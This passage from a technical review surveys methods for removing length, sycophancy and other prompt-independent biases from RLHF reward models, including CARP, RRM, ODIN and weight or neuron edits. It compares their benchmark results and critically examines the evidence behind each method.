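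Independence from the prompt is a strong assumption for an artefact such as length. If prompts that ask for explanations usually get long answers, length helps to predict the prompt, and a decoder trained to minimise its error will use it. Sampling several responses per prompt doesn't remove the problem, because all the responses to an essay prompt will be long.

The bound on a new response also contains a term that doesn't shrink with more training data. This term is proportional to the strength of the artefacts and grows with the number of features in the dictionary. Averaging over many responses removes artefacts from the decoder's weights, but a new response still contains its own. So the theorem guarantees a score nearly free of artefacts only if the artefacts were already weak.

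### What the decoder detects

Lu and colleagues tested the decoder on 300 preference pairs, 100 each on helpfulness, mathematics and safety. A language model rewrote each chosen response without changing its facts, making half longer and half more sycophantic. The table shows how often the decoder's error was lower for the chosen response than for its rewrite, and how often it was lower for the chosen response than for the rejected one.

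| Decoder's training data | Chosen against rewrite | Chosen against rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 prompts, one response each | 79.3% | 48.3% |
| 80,000 prompts, one response each | 83.3% | 48.7% |
| 20,000 prompts, four responses each | 87.7% | 48.7% |

Four responses per prompt worked better than four times as many prompts, as the theory suggests. The advantage was about 13 of the 300 pairs. Each figure comes from the decoder's best point in training, so it may slightly overstate performance.

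The 87.7% does not fit the theory well, though. The rewrites change only the style, so a score that ignored style would give both versions the same value and favour each about half the time. The decoder instead penalises the added text slightly but quite consistently. In one example, the error rose from 0.7713 for a plain answer about tacos to 0.7767 for a gushing one. This penalty may well be useful in a reward model, but it means the score still depends on padding.

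"Sycophantic" also has a narrower meaning here than in the earlier sections. It covers compliments and polite preambles but not endorsement of a user's false belief, because the rewriting instructions forbid any change of stance. A response that endorses a false belief repeats what the prompt says, so the decoder could probably reconstruct the prompt more easily from it than from a correction.

Lu and colleagues regard the 48.7% as a good sign, because it means the score adds something new instead of copying the annotators' preferences. It could equally mean that the score doesn't measure which of two real answers is better. If the chosen responses generally serve the prompt's intent better, as the method assumes, a good measure of intent should score them higher at least slightly more often than not. A decoder that skipped the sparse autoencoder and read the response's vector directly scored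 them higher in 60.0% of pairs, but it recognised only 74.7% of rewrites. The sparse features seem to have made the decoder better at detecting padding but worse at detecting whatever people preferred.

### Rewrites as a test of the reward model

To see whether the score changed the reward models themselves, Lu and colleagues made three versions of each chosen response. They lengthened it without changing its content, shortened that longer version again, and wrote another long version that drifted slightly off topic. In an example about why the Kardashians are famous, the drifting version wanders into how social media has blurred public and private life. The results are for helpfulness prompts:

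| Reward model | Long against shortened | Long on-topic against long drifting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2 billion parameters | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| CARP, 2 billion | 48.2% | 56.4% |
| Ordinary, 9 billion | 24.6% | 50.0% |
| CARP, 9 billion | 48.0% | 64.2% |

The figure in the length comparison is presumably how often the reward model preferred the shortened version, though Lu and colleagues don't spell this out. If so, the larger ordinary model preferred the long version about three times in four. If the figure instead counts wins for the long version, that model had the opposite bias. Either way, CARP brought the rate close to 50%, which is the right target because the two versions have the same content.

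On drift, the larger ordinary model did no better than chance, and the smaller one usually scored the drifting answer higher. CARP improved both by 14 to 17 points. This result is more interesting than the one on length because both responses are long, so the reward model has to identify which one keeps to the question. Even with CARP, the better model scored the drifting answer higher more than a third of the time. Lu and colleagues did not run RRM on these rewrites, so it is unclear whether borrowed responses would have helped as much.

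### Correct refusals and wrong answers

Reconstruction error is a poor measure for refusals. Suppose a user asks how to make a poison and the model replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The same reply would suit many other dangerous requests, so it gives the decoder almost no information about this one. A response that gives the recipe contains enough information to reconstruct it. The score therefore favours the harmful answer, and CARP would discount the pairs in which annotators chose the refusal.

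Lu and colleagues handle this with a threshold $\tau$. If the chosen response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than $\tau$, they drop the added term and use ordinary training for that pair. At $\tau=0.005$, this affects about 7% of the pairs. For the 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy on RewardBench's safety group was 65.7% with a threshold too high to have any effect and 79.1% at 0.005. Ordinary training reached 83.2%, so the threshold recovers most of the loss. With the larger model, CARP scored 88.2% on safety, compared with 89.7% for ordinary training.

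The threshold selects any pair in which the chosen response looks much less like an answer to its prompt, whether or not that response is a refusal, and it misses refusals that mention the request in enough detail to keep the error low. Other good answers may be affected in the same way as refusals. "Yes" and "1889" are each correct for many questions and reveal very little about any of them, so a reply that restates the question before answering it will probably score higher.

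A wrong answer on the right topic causes the opposite difficulty, because its error is low. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" points to the user's question about as clearly as the true answer does. In Lu and colleagues' example, the original answer about tacos wrongly adds that some places call them burritos, but the user's question is still clear from it. The mathematics pairs give more systematic evidence that the decoder did not separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, since it preferred the chosen solution to the rejected one only 47% of the time.

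Lu and colleagues accept this limitation and leave factual accuracy to the human labels. That would be reasonable if the score made only a small adjustment. But if $k$ is as large as it appears, about half of the mathematics pairs would have almost no influence in the second pass, because the correct solution in those pairs happens to have the slightly higher error.

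## Modelling the unwanted part separately

RRM, Crome and CARP change the training pairs or how much each pair counts. Other methods represent the unwanted preference separately, for example in a second model, an extra output or a direction in the network's internal vector, and remove it before anyone uses the score. Most of these methods require the developer to name the unwanted feature, usually length. A few don't, because they assume that the unwanted preference is easier to learn than the wanted one.

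None of these methods isolates the whole prompt-free reward $c(y)$. Removing a named feature such as length leaves the preference for fluent text in place, which is usually what a developer wants. But it can also remove some of the interaction $i(x,y)$, since length is worth rewarding when the user asks for an essay.

### A small model for the easy patterns

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two reward models side by side, a main model with 7 billion parameters and a "bias-only expert" with 560 million. The smaller model was meant to pick up length, although length was not given as an input. To encourage this, they kept the model small, gave it a higher learning rate, which favours coarse patterns, and added random noise to the vectors representing its input words. The noise blurs the meaning of the words but leaves their number unchanged.

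The two models form a product of experts, a technique that Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002. Write $\Delta_m$ for the main model's reward gap and $\Delta_b$ for the small model's. Each gap gives a probability of preferring the chosen response. Multiplying the two probabilities, and rescaling so that the two possible outcomes sum to 1, gives

$$\frac{\sigma(\Delta_m)\,\sigma(\Delta_b)}{\sigma(\Delta_m)\,\sigma(\Delta_b)+\sigma(-\Delta_m)\,\sigma(-\Delta_b)} = \sigma(\Delta_m+\Delta_b),$$

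so multiplying probabilities amounts to adding gaps. (This is the standard form. The formula printed in the paper applies a further logistic step, so the code may differ in detail.)

Each pair now pushes on the main model with strength $1-\sigma(\Delta_m+\Delta_b)$. Suppose the main model still scores both responses equally, so $\Delta_m=0$. If it were training alone, the push would be 0.5. If the small model already scores the chosen response 3 higher, the push drops to 0.05. If the chosen response is the shorter one and the small model scores the other 3 higher, the push rises to 0.95. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs where length predicts the wrong response. After training, the developer discards the small model and uses the main model's score.

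The weakness is that the loss depends only on the sum of the two models' gaps, so every pair gives both gaps the same gradient, and nothing in the loss determines which model learns the preference for length. The separation depends entirely on the small model's size, learning rate and noise, and it was only partly successful. With BLOOMZ as the base model, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24, but with LLaMA it fell only from 0.26 to 0.24.

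The bias-only expert also seems to have learned more than length. Shen, Zheng and colleagues found that its accuracy was within one percentage point of the main expert's at all four sizes they compared, rising from 56.4% at 560 million parameters to 66.7% at 7.1 billion. Measuring length doesn't take a large network, so the larger bias-only experts had probably learned much more than that, and discarding them may remove sound judgements along with the bias.

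The main expert's accuracy on held-out pairs was about 67.5%, compared with 66.9% for ordinary training. The effect on policies was clearer. In one experiment, reinforcement learning made answers 34% longer with an ordinary reward model but only 14% longer with the main expert. Human judges gave the policy trained with the main expert a win rate of 57.5% against the other policy, with ties counted as half a win.

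The bias-only expert takes both the prompt and the response as input, so it could also learn shortcuts that need the prompt, such as agreement with the user. Deleting the prompt from its input would restrict it to response-only preferences, but its developers did not try this. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li et al., 2025) uses a similar method for reward models that judge answers about images. It trains an auxiliary model on the text alone and gives more weight to the pairs that this model gets wrong. The text still includes the prompt, so the method separates the image from the text. The same method could separate the prompt from the response if the auxiliary model were trained on the responses alone.

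As in the earlier tests on partial inputs, though, a model given only the responses can be right for good reasons. In those cases, giving less weight to the pairs it gets right would weaken preferences that the developer should keep.

### Why an information bottleneck is a different idea

Miao and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, also avoid naming features. They train the reward model's internal vector to keep information that predicts the preference label and to discard other information about the input. In outline, if $V$ is the vector and $C$ the label, training raises

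$$\mathrm{MI}(V;C) - \beta\,\mathrm{MI}(V;X,Y),$$

where $X$ is the prompt, $Y$ the response and $\beta$ sets how strongly to compress.

The bottleneck looks similar to Mao and colleagues' definition because both use mutual information, but it compresses the prompt and the response together. It separates what predicts the label from what doesn't, whereas a prompt-free split separates what the response contributes alone from what depends on the prompt. Training the bottleneck therefore favours keeping a response-only feature that predicts the labels.

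A tight bottleneck could discard information about the prompt before it discards length. In the dataset where the longer response wins 80% of the time, one bit recording which response is longer removes 0.28 bits of uncertainty about the label, whereas judging whether a response suits its prompt may require keeping many details of both. The bottleneck should be better at removing features that don't predict the labels, such as incidental wording that a reward model would otherwise memorise.

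### A separate output for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, name the feature and measure it directly. Their reward model computes one internal vector for each prompt and response, as usual, but has two linear outputs, $r_Q$ for quality and $r_L$ for length. During training, the score in the Bradley-Terry loss is $r_Q+r_L$. The sum of two linear outputs of the same vector is just another linear output, so this loss can't determine how to divide the score between them. Two additional losses do that:

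$$L_{\text{length}} = \left|\rho(r_Q,\ell)\right| - \rho(r_L,\ell), \qquad L_{\text{orth}} = \left|w_Q\cdot w_L\right|.$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of tokens in the response, $\rho$ is the correlation across a training batch, and $w_Q$ and $w_L$ are the weights of the two outputs. The length loss reaches its minimum of −1 when $r_L$ has a correlation of 1 with length and $r_Q$ has a correlation of 0. The other loss pushes $w_Q$ and $w_L$ towards being orthogonal. Setting $w_Q$ to zero would satisfy both losses without the model learning anything about quality, so they normalise the weights to prevent this. After training, they drop the length output and use only $r_Q$.

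They trained the model from Vicuna-7B on about 22,000 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and rated. A rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy on held-out pairs changed much less. The last two rows below follow from the published figures and the share of test pairs in which the chosen response is longer (66%).

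| | Ordinary reward model | Quality output of ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when the chosen response is longer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when the rejected response is longer | 39.3% | 45.4% |
| Accuracy if both cases were equally common | 63.1% | 63.9% |
| Share of pairs in which it prefers the longer response | 78% | 73% |

The quality output still scores the longer response higher in 73% of pairs, which is more often than the annotators preferred it. When the shorter response is better, the output does worse than guessing. On a test balanced by length, it would improve on ordinary training by less than a point.

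The prompt-only term $a(x)$ may explain how a reward model can strongly prefer longer responses even when length and score have zero correlation. Suppose two responses to one prompt have 100 and 200 tokens and score 1 and 2, while two responses to another prompt have 300 and 400 tokens and score 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation between length and score across the four responses is zero, yet the longer response scores higher under both prompts. The network can use $a(x)$ to reduce the correlation by lowering the scores of all responses to prompts that usually get long answers. It could not reduce a penalty this way if the penalty were computed among responses to the same prompt.

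Fein and colleagues found a similar discrepancy when they tested the correction that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across responses to many prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among 64 responses to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters for best-of-N, the average rose from 0.10 to 0.12.

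ODIN nevertheless improved the policies that Chen and colleagues trained with it. They compared policies at equal average answer lengths because their automatic judge, GPT-4, is biased towards long answers. At lengths of 210 tokens or more, policies trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model, even when those also had a length penalty and more tuning. Eight students, who rated answers to 60 prompts in each comparison, also preferred ODIN's policies at every length tested. A modest change in how a reward model ranks pairs may matter more after training has optimised a policy against that model thousands of times.

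The method needs a measure of every part of the score except one. To split off formatting as well, a developer would need a third output and a way to measure formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoid extra outputs by adding training data. For each of their named features, they construct pairs in which the rejected response exaggerates the feature, then continue training the reward model on them. The reward models' average disagreement with the human majority on the rewritten pairs fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change in overall accuracy on RewardBench.

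### Removing a direction from a finished model

Three methods from 2026 edit a reward model after training. The simplest relies on the fact that the last step of most reward models is linear, $r = w\cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the last internal vector and $w$ the output weights. Suppose $p$ is a direction of length 1 along which $h$ differs between padded and concise answers. Removing that component from $h$ gives

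$$w\cdot\left[h-(p\cdot h)\,p\right] = \left[w-(w\cdot p)\,p\right]\cdot h,$$

so editing every vector is equivalent to editing the output weights once.

Fein and colleagues find $p$ by subtracting the average vector for concise answers from the average for padded ones. Their length edit lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 0.8 points. The table shows its effect on the school mathematics problems, as the percentage of pairs in which each reward model preferred a correct answer to a wrong one.

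| Reward model | Concise answer, before and after | Padded answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5, 45.8 | 83.7, 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 79.3, 78.9 | 67.5, 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 84.9, 84.5 | 71.0, 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | 81.2, 81.9 | 56.2, 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 75.2, 75.3 | 67.7, 69.8 |

The edit removed DeBERTa's preference for padding, which had hidden that the model could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. It also removed most of the penalty on padding in three of the newer models, but did little for Skywork-Llama. For AllenAI-Llama, the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 rose from 0.37 to 0.44 after the edit, so a developer who checked only that correlation would have concluded that the edit had failed.

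Hedging was the easiest bias to remove. When a correct answer began with words such as "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After the edit, the drop was at most 1.8 points in any model, and in two of them hedged answers did slightly better than direct ones.

A preference for answers in a certain position in the list of options was harder to remove. On the multiple-choice mathematics problems, the spread in DeBERTa's accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, but Skywork-Llama's stayed at about 7.6. This bias depends on the prompt, because the list of options is part of the prompt. A single direction in $h$ can carry a bias of this kind, as well as one that depends only on the response, because $h$ contains information about both the prompt and the response.

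The edit did not work for sycophancy. It removes the direction that separates agreeing with the user's suggestion from disagreeing, but agreement is sometimes right. On the mathematics problems, the edit increased how often AllenAI-Llama followed a wrong suggestion on questions it could otherwise answer, from 75.6% to 88.7%. On questions it otherwise got wrong, the edit reduced how often it followed a correct suggestion, from 96.3% to 27.6%. In other cases the edit reduced both kinds of agreement. Fein and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell harmful agreement from helpful agreement using $h$. The classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If $h$ barely distinguishes the two, no edit to the output weights can remove harmful agreement and keep helpful agreement.

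They also classify a preference for the styles of particular language models as resistant, but the evidence for that is weaker. In four of the five reward models, removing one direction left a classifier's accuracy at recognising the style close to chance, much as it did for length.

Combining the edits for length, hedging and position (and, in the per-model figures, stated confidence) lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count this as no meaningful loss, but their margin of 5 points is generous, since they chose it to match the spread among the leading models on the benchmark. The largest loss was 1.9 points, for AllenAI-Llama.

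### Holding selected neurons at their usual values

Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons throughout the network. They measure five features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt's words, exclamation marks and bold text. For each feature, they find the neurons whose activity at the last token rises or falls most consistently with it. When the reward model scores a response, they replace the activity of those neurons with its median over 500 RewardBench examples. If $m^*$ stands for these fixed values, the reward gap becomes

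$$r(x,y^+;m^*) - r(x,y^-;m^*).$$

The aim is to compare the two responses as if they had the same amount of each feature. This works only to the extent that the selected neurons represent those features and nothing else. A neuron that responds to length may also respond to detail that improves an answer, and other neurons may represent length too.

They tested the method on GRM, with 2 billion parameters, and FsfairX, with 7 billion. The edit covered 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and 0.085% in FsfairX, and its effect on accuracy was tiny:

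| | GRM, before and after | FsfairX, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, all pairs | 88.96, 89.13 | 86.68, 86.80 |
| RewardBench, better response shorter | 89.34, 89.42 | 77.93, 78.02 |
| RewardBench, better response has fewer paragraphs | 90.68, 89.61 | 75.63, 74.91 |
| RM-Bench, hard items | 45.68, 47.59 | 49.82, 49.04 |

The gains in the second row correspond to roughly one additional correct pair for each model. Accuracy fell when the better response had fewer paragraphs, although the edit was meant to raise it there. The clearest improvement was GRM's on the hard items of RM-Bench, where the better answer has the plainer style. Shinoda and colleagues present the absence of large losses as the method's advantage over corrections based only on length. But for FsfairX, subtracting the length trend raised overall accuracy on RewardBench to 90.08%, a much larger gain than the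 edit produced. Shinoda and colleagues also used RewardBench examples to choose how many neurons to edit, so the scores on the rest of RewardBench are weak evidence of how the method performs on unfamiliar data.

The policy results look better. Each reward model labelled responses, and the labels were used to train language models with direct preference optimisation. On AlpacaEval 2, the neuron edit to GRM raised a Llama policy's length-adjusted win rate from 37.5% to 41.9%. Labels from a reward model with 70 billion parameters gave a similar result (40.6%). A simple length penalty reached 44.5%, but it lowered the unadjusted win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%, while the neuron edit raised it to 50.1%.

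For GRM, the share of labelled pairs in which the longer response won fell from 54.9% to 51.7%, so weaker length bias may have contributed. For FsfairX, the share stayed at about 63%, yet the Llama policy's adjusted win rate rose from 37.8% to 39.5%. Reduced length bias can't explain that rise, but ordinary variation between training runs could.

### Choosing edits for each dataset

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the output weights, as the direction-removal method in effect does, but adjust both the strength of the edit and the choice of features. They start from seven named features: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. An encoder learns to read the amount of each feature from the reward model's internal vector, using natural differences between responses and, for most features, rewrites that raise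 or lower the feature. For feature $a$, let $C_a$ be the covariance between the internal vector and the encoder's reading. The edited weights are

$$w_a(\lambda) = w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C_a}{C_a\cdot C_a}\,C_a.$$

Multiplying by $C_a$ gives $w_a(\lambda)\cdot C_a = (1-\lambda)\,(w\cdot C_a)$. At $\lambda=1$, the reward no longer varies linearly with the feature on the data used to build the edit. At $\lambda=1.5$, the edited model penalises the feature half as strongly as the original model rewarded it.

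For each feature, the method picks the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out Skywork pairs by more than 2 points. For a new dataset, it ranks the features by how strongly the reward varies with them and by how much each edit would change the scores, then applies up to four edits. This step uses the new responses but not their labels, and 200 pairs were enough to reproduce the top choice 97% of the time.

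Liu, Miao and colleagues compared the method with two kinds of additional training. One used borrowed responses, following RRM, and the other used rewrites that change one named feature, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues do. The figures are average accuracies for five reward models, in percent.

| | RM-Bench, hard items | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.5 | 32.8 | 67.0 |
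| RRM-style training | 56.8 | 37.6 | 71.6 |
| Training on rewrites | 54.5 | 37.0 | 70.5 |
| One edit | 58.7 | 48.5 | 73.0 |
| Up to four edits | 60.8 | 50.8 | 73.9 |

On average, even a single edit beat both kinds of training on all three tests, but the tests favour any change that weakens a preference for elaborate style. Arena-StyleConflict consists of 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response and the longer one had at least as much formatting. A rule that always picked the shorter response would score 100%, so the test can't detect an edit that weakens that preference too much.

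For the Skywork-Qwen reward model with 1.7 billion parameters, an edit at $\lambda=1$, where the reward stops varying with length, raised accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict by 4.0 points. The method selected a larger $\lambda$, which raised it by 16.4 points, so most of the gain came from penalising length. This penalty may help if the encoder captures only part of the length preference, but it would do harm on prompts that call for long answers.

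The hard items of RM-Bench have a similar slant, and a correction based only on length has already raised accuracy on them while lowering it on the easy ones. Liu, Miao and colleagues do not appear to report results for the easy items or for a general test such as RewardBench. The main safeguard is the limit of 2 points on the Skywork pairs, which probably resemble the data most of these reward models were trained on. The JudgeBiasBench result is an average over seven biases, so it doesn't show which of them persisted.

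Their policy experiments provide some evidence that the edits did not simply favour short answers. They trained two small language models on the same prompts, once with the original version of a reward model and once with the edited version, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged 100 answers from each resulting model. For Qwen3-4B, the edited reward cut the share of needlessly long answers from 74% to 58% and raised the quality rating from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share fell from 70% to 55% while quality stayed at about 4.0. Sycophantic answers fell from 8% to 4% for Qwen and from 11% to 3% for Llama, but these are differences of only four and eight answers.

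## Does separation improve accuracy on unfamiliar data?

Correcting a reward model for length helps only where length misleads it. RRM, CARP and the selection rule of Mao and colleagues target prompt-independent preferences in general, without needing a list of features to correct. If they succeed, their reward models should rank responses more accurately on data from new sources. Tests of all three on RewardBench gave mostly positive results, but it is less clear how much of the improvement comes from separating prompt-independent from prompt-dependent reward.

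### RewardBench results side by side

Each cell in the table lists accuracy in percent for ordinary training, then RRM, then the study's own method if it has one other than RRM. "Mixed" is about 700,000 preference pairs from eight public sources, including SHP, the Reddit dataset. The average counts the four groups equally. A dash means the study gives a single figure with no spread across runs.

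| Study | Base model | Training pairs | Runs | Chat | Chat-hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Llama-3, 8B | Mixed, 300,000 | 3 | 93, 95, 96 | 50, 56, 59 | 67, 75, 81 | 78, 82, 89 | 72, 77, 82 |
| Mao and colleagues | Mistral, 7B | Mixed, 300,000 | 3 | 90, 94, 94 | 49, 52, 56 | 60, 65, 69 | 69, 70, 81 | 66, 70, 75 |
| Mao and colleagues | Llama-3, 8B | SHP | 3 | 91, 93, 95 | 39, 45, 46 | 46, 54, 61 | 75, 77, 88 | 63, 67, 72 |
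| Mao and colleagues | Mistral, 7B | SHP | 3 | 84, 89, 90 | 33, 37, 39 | 45, 48, 52 | 59, 58, 74 | 55, 58, 64 |
| Liu and colleagues (RRM) | Gemma-2, 9B | Mixed, 700,000 | – | 97.8, 96.5 | 51.5, 65.6 | 78.5, 83.9 | 94.6, 90.6 | 80.6, 84.2 |
| Lu and colleagues (CARP) | Gemma-2, 9B | Mixed, 70,000 | – | 96.4, 97.2, 94.7 | 63.4, 68.0, 68.9 | 89.7, 81.0, 88.2 | 82.9, 91.4, 89.9 | 83.1, 84.4, 85.4 |
| Lu and colleagues (CARP) | Gemma-2, 2B | Mixed, 70,000 | – | 97.8, 96.4, 96.9 | 54.8, 57.2, 59.0 | 83.2, 68.9, 79.1 | 66.2, 79.5, 71.6 | 75.5, 75.5, 76.6 |

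Mao and colleagues' method beat ordinary training by 9 or 10 points and RRM by 5 or 6 in all four of their comparisons. The averages have standard deviations of 1 to 4 points across the three runs, so the gains over ordinary training are unlikely to be due to chance. About two thirds of each gain comes from safety and reasoning. Accuracy on Chat-hard, the group that depends most on reading the prompt closely, rose by 6 to 9 points, but with SHP as training data it stayed below the 50% expected from guessing.

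Lu and colleagues prefer an average that counts every pair equally. On that measure, with the larger base model, ordinary training scores 83.22%, RRM 85.93% and CARP 86.83%. With the smaller one, ordinary training scores 72.46%, RRM 75.51% and CARP 74.54%. RRM's lead over CARP on the smaller model reverses when the average counts every group equally instead.

The choice of average matters because the groups differ greatly in size. *CDRRM* (2026), a paper on reward models that write their own grading criteria, gives sizes of 358, 456, 740 and 1,431 pairs. It lists safety as the largest group, but the weighted averages for CARP can be reproduced only if reasoning has 1,431 pairs and safety has 740. Reasoning then makes up 48% of the weighted average, compared with 25% of the simple average.

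RRM's original gain is smaller under the same weights. Its simple average rose 3.5 points, from 80.61% to 84.15%. If the group scores are plain percentages of pairs, RRM ranked about 64 more chat-hard pairs and 40 more safety pairs correctly, but about 57 fewer reasoning pairs and 5 fewer chat pairs, for a net gain of 42 pairs out of 2,985, or 1.4 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that artefacts matter less in mathematics and code, where developers can often check answers directly instead of using a reward model. That could explain why RRM didn't improve accuracy on reasoning, but it doesn't explain why accuracy fell.

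### How well the gains replicate

RRM is the only one of the three methods that other research groups appear to have tested. Besides the reruns in the table, Srivastava and colleagues ran it on UltraFeedback with three base models, training each as a Bradley-Terry reward model and as a model that reads two responses together and chooses between them. Together with the original experiment, these tests give thirteen comparisons between RRM and ordinary training, not counting one repeated run.

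RRM had the higher average in twelve of the thirteen comparisons and tied in the other. It improved chat-hard in all thirteen, by between 2 and 14 points. Twelve of the comparisons come from groups that were presenting a rival method and had no reason to favour RRM, which makes this the best-supported result of any method discussed here. The result fits the idea that training on responses borrowed from other prompts makes a reward model's scores depend more on the prompt. But chat-hard also contains wrong answers that look more polished than the right ones, so a weaker preference for polish would raise the score too.

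None of the thirteen comparisons shows that RRM's labels are responsible for the gain. In the original experiment, the ordinary model trained on 700,000 examples and RRM on 2.4 million, both for one pass, so RRM also had more than three times as many updates. A control trained on ordinary pairs for the same number of updates as RRM would show whether the extra updates contributed to the gain.

The results on reasoning are much less stable, with changes under RRM ranging from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 33. The largest gain came from a 2-billion-parameter model that had scored 47% on reasoning after ordinary training. That gain accounts for most of the model's 12-point rise in average score.

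No one seems to have independently tested the selection rule of Mao and colleagues, and the unreleased code and missing settings would make this difficult. They attribute their lead over RRM to training only on real pairs with human labels, whereas RRM's mismatched pairs may disturb useful preferences. No experiment isolates this difference, but adding the mismatched pairs to their method would be one way to check.

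Tuning may also have inflated some of the gains. Mao and colleagues picked the best of four settings, but those settings differed by only 2 points. The choice mattered more for CARP. Lu and colleagues tested four values of $k$, the strength of the reconstruction score, on RewardBench itself and reported the best. For the larger model, the weighted averages were 83.04%, 85.63%, 86.20% and 86.83%. The best setting beat ordinary training by 3.6 points, but the average gain across all four was 2.2 points, and the smallest $k$ did slightly worse than ordinary training. Lu and colleagues ran RRM with its developers' recommended settings and did no such search, so the difference in tuning could explain CARP's lead of only 0.9 points over RRM on the larger model.

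### The disagreement over safety

In the experiments of Mao and colleagues, RRM raised safety accuracy by 3 to 8 points and their own method raised it by 7 to 15. In those of Lu and colleagues, RRM lowered it by 9 points for the larger model and 14 for the smaller one, and CARP lowered it by 1.5 and 4. Sorting the thirteen RRM comparisons by the safety accuracy of the ordinary model reveals a pattern:

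| Ordinary model's accuracy on safety | Change under RRM, in points |
|---|---|
| 42% to 50% | +5.6, +3, +8, −0.1 |
| 60% to 74% | +5, +8, +4.4, +3.8, +1.3 |
| 77% to 79% | −2.8, +5.4 |
| 83% to 90% | −14.3, −8.8 |

RRM mostly helped models that were poor at safety, and it hurt the two that were best. Part of this is expected, because any other method looks worse against a baseline that scored high by chance. But random variation between runs is usually only a few points, too little to explain a 14-point drop.

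A more likely reason is that weak and strong models have different response-only preferences. Refusals tend to be short, so a model that favours long, thorough answers will score them too low, and weakening that preference improves safety. A model that is right 90% of the time has learned to favour refusals where they are appropriate. Some of that preference is probably response-only, since "I can't help with that" reads the same under any prompt, and RRM trains against it by labelling a refusal and a harmful answer a tie when both are taken from other prompts.

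The baselines explain much of the disagreement. Liu et al. and Lu et al. both used Gemma-2 9B and data from the same collection, and their RRMs had similar safety scores, 83.9% and 81.0%. Their baselines scored 78.5% and 89.7%. Lu et al.'s baseline was a Bradley-Terry model trained for two epochs on a tenth as many pairs, while Liu et al.'s read both responses together and trained for one epoch. Nobody has tested which of these differences caused the gap between the baselines.

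The two studies also handled ties differently. The original RRM predicts a probability for each pair, with a target of 0.5 for ties. Lu and colleagues adapted RRM to a Bradley-Terry model by penalising the squared reward gap on tied pairs. For a gap $\Delta r$, the gradient of this penalty has magnitude $2|\Delta r|$, which is 6 at a gap of 3. Crome's loss for ties, the Bradley-Terry version of the 0.5 target, has a gradient of only 0.45 there. The squared penalty's gradient is about 8 times as large for small gaps, and the ratio grows as the gap widens. Unless Lu and colleagues gave the penalty a small weight, it would have strongly reduced any wide gap between a refusal and a harmful answer in a tied pair. This could explain why the safety scores of their version of RRM fell so much further than any in the other studies.

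CARP's losses come instead from the reconstruction score's bias against refusals. The effect grew with the strength of the score. For the smaller model, safety fell from 83.2% to 77.4% and chat-hard rose from 54.8% to 62.7% as $k$ went from 0 to 64,000. Both trends are steady enough to suggest that this trade-off between the two groups comes from the method and not from noise. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* reports a similar limit for its own method, in which giving the debiasing term too much weight minimises the measured bias but causes a large drop in RewardBench accuracy.

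Mao and colleagues' selection rule avoids both problems because it uses no artificial ties and no reconstruction score. But the best ordinary model in their experiments scored only 67% on safety. The rule might also do harm when a model already favours refusals for good reason, because it defers the pairs on which a response-only preference agrees with the annotator. A test on a baseline that scores 85% or 90% on safety would settle this.

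### What a higher RewardBench score means

RewardBench's pairs come from different sources than the training data, but not all of its tasks are new. The mixed training data include about 27,000 pairs on safety and 162,000 from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems. Training on SHP is a stricter test because SHP contains only Reddit posts and replies. Ordinary training scored 9 and 11 points lower on SHP than on the mixed data, although SHP also has fewer pairs. Mao and colleagues' method gained about 9 points with either training set, so there is no sign that it helps more when the training data are further from the test.

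To show that a method improves generalisation in particular, a study must also report accuracy on held-back pairs from the training source. If that accuracy rises just as much, the method has improved the reward model overall. None of the three studies in the table appears to report it. The best evidence comes from the earlier comparison by Srivastava and colleagues, in which RRM gained 0.2 points on held-back UltraFeedback pairs and 4.3 on RewardBench. RRM, at least, seems to help mostly on unfamiliar data.

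RewardBench also has style cues, as Shinoda and colleagues found when they split its pairs by whether the better response was longer or shorter. Subtracting the length trend from FsfairX's scores raised its overall accuracy by 3.4 points. This correction ignores the prompt, but its gain is about as large as the main gains reported for RRM and CARP, so a gain of that size isn't enough to show that a reward model has learned to use the prompt. Testing RRM, CARP and the selection rule on the same split would show whether their gains come mainly from pairs where the shorter response is better.

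Accuracy on reasoning can also improve a lot without better use of the prompt. Qi and colleagues achieved a gain about as large as the selection rule's by training on only the first 40% of each response.

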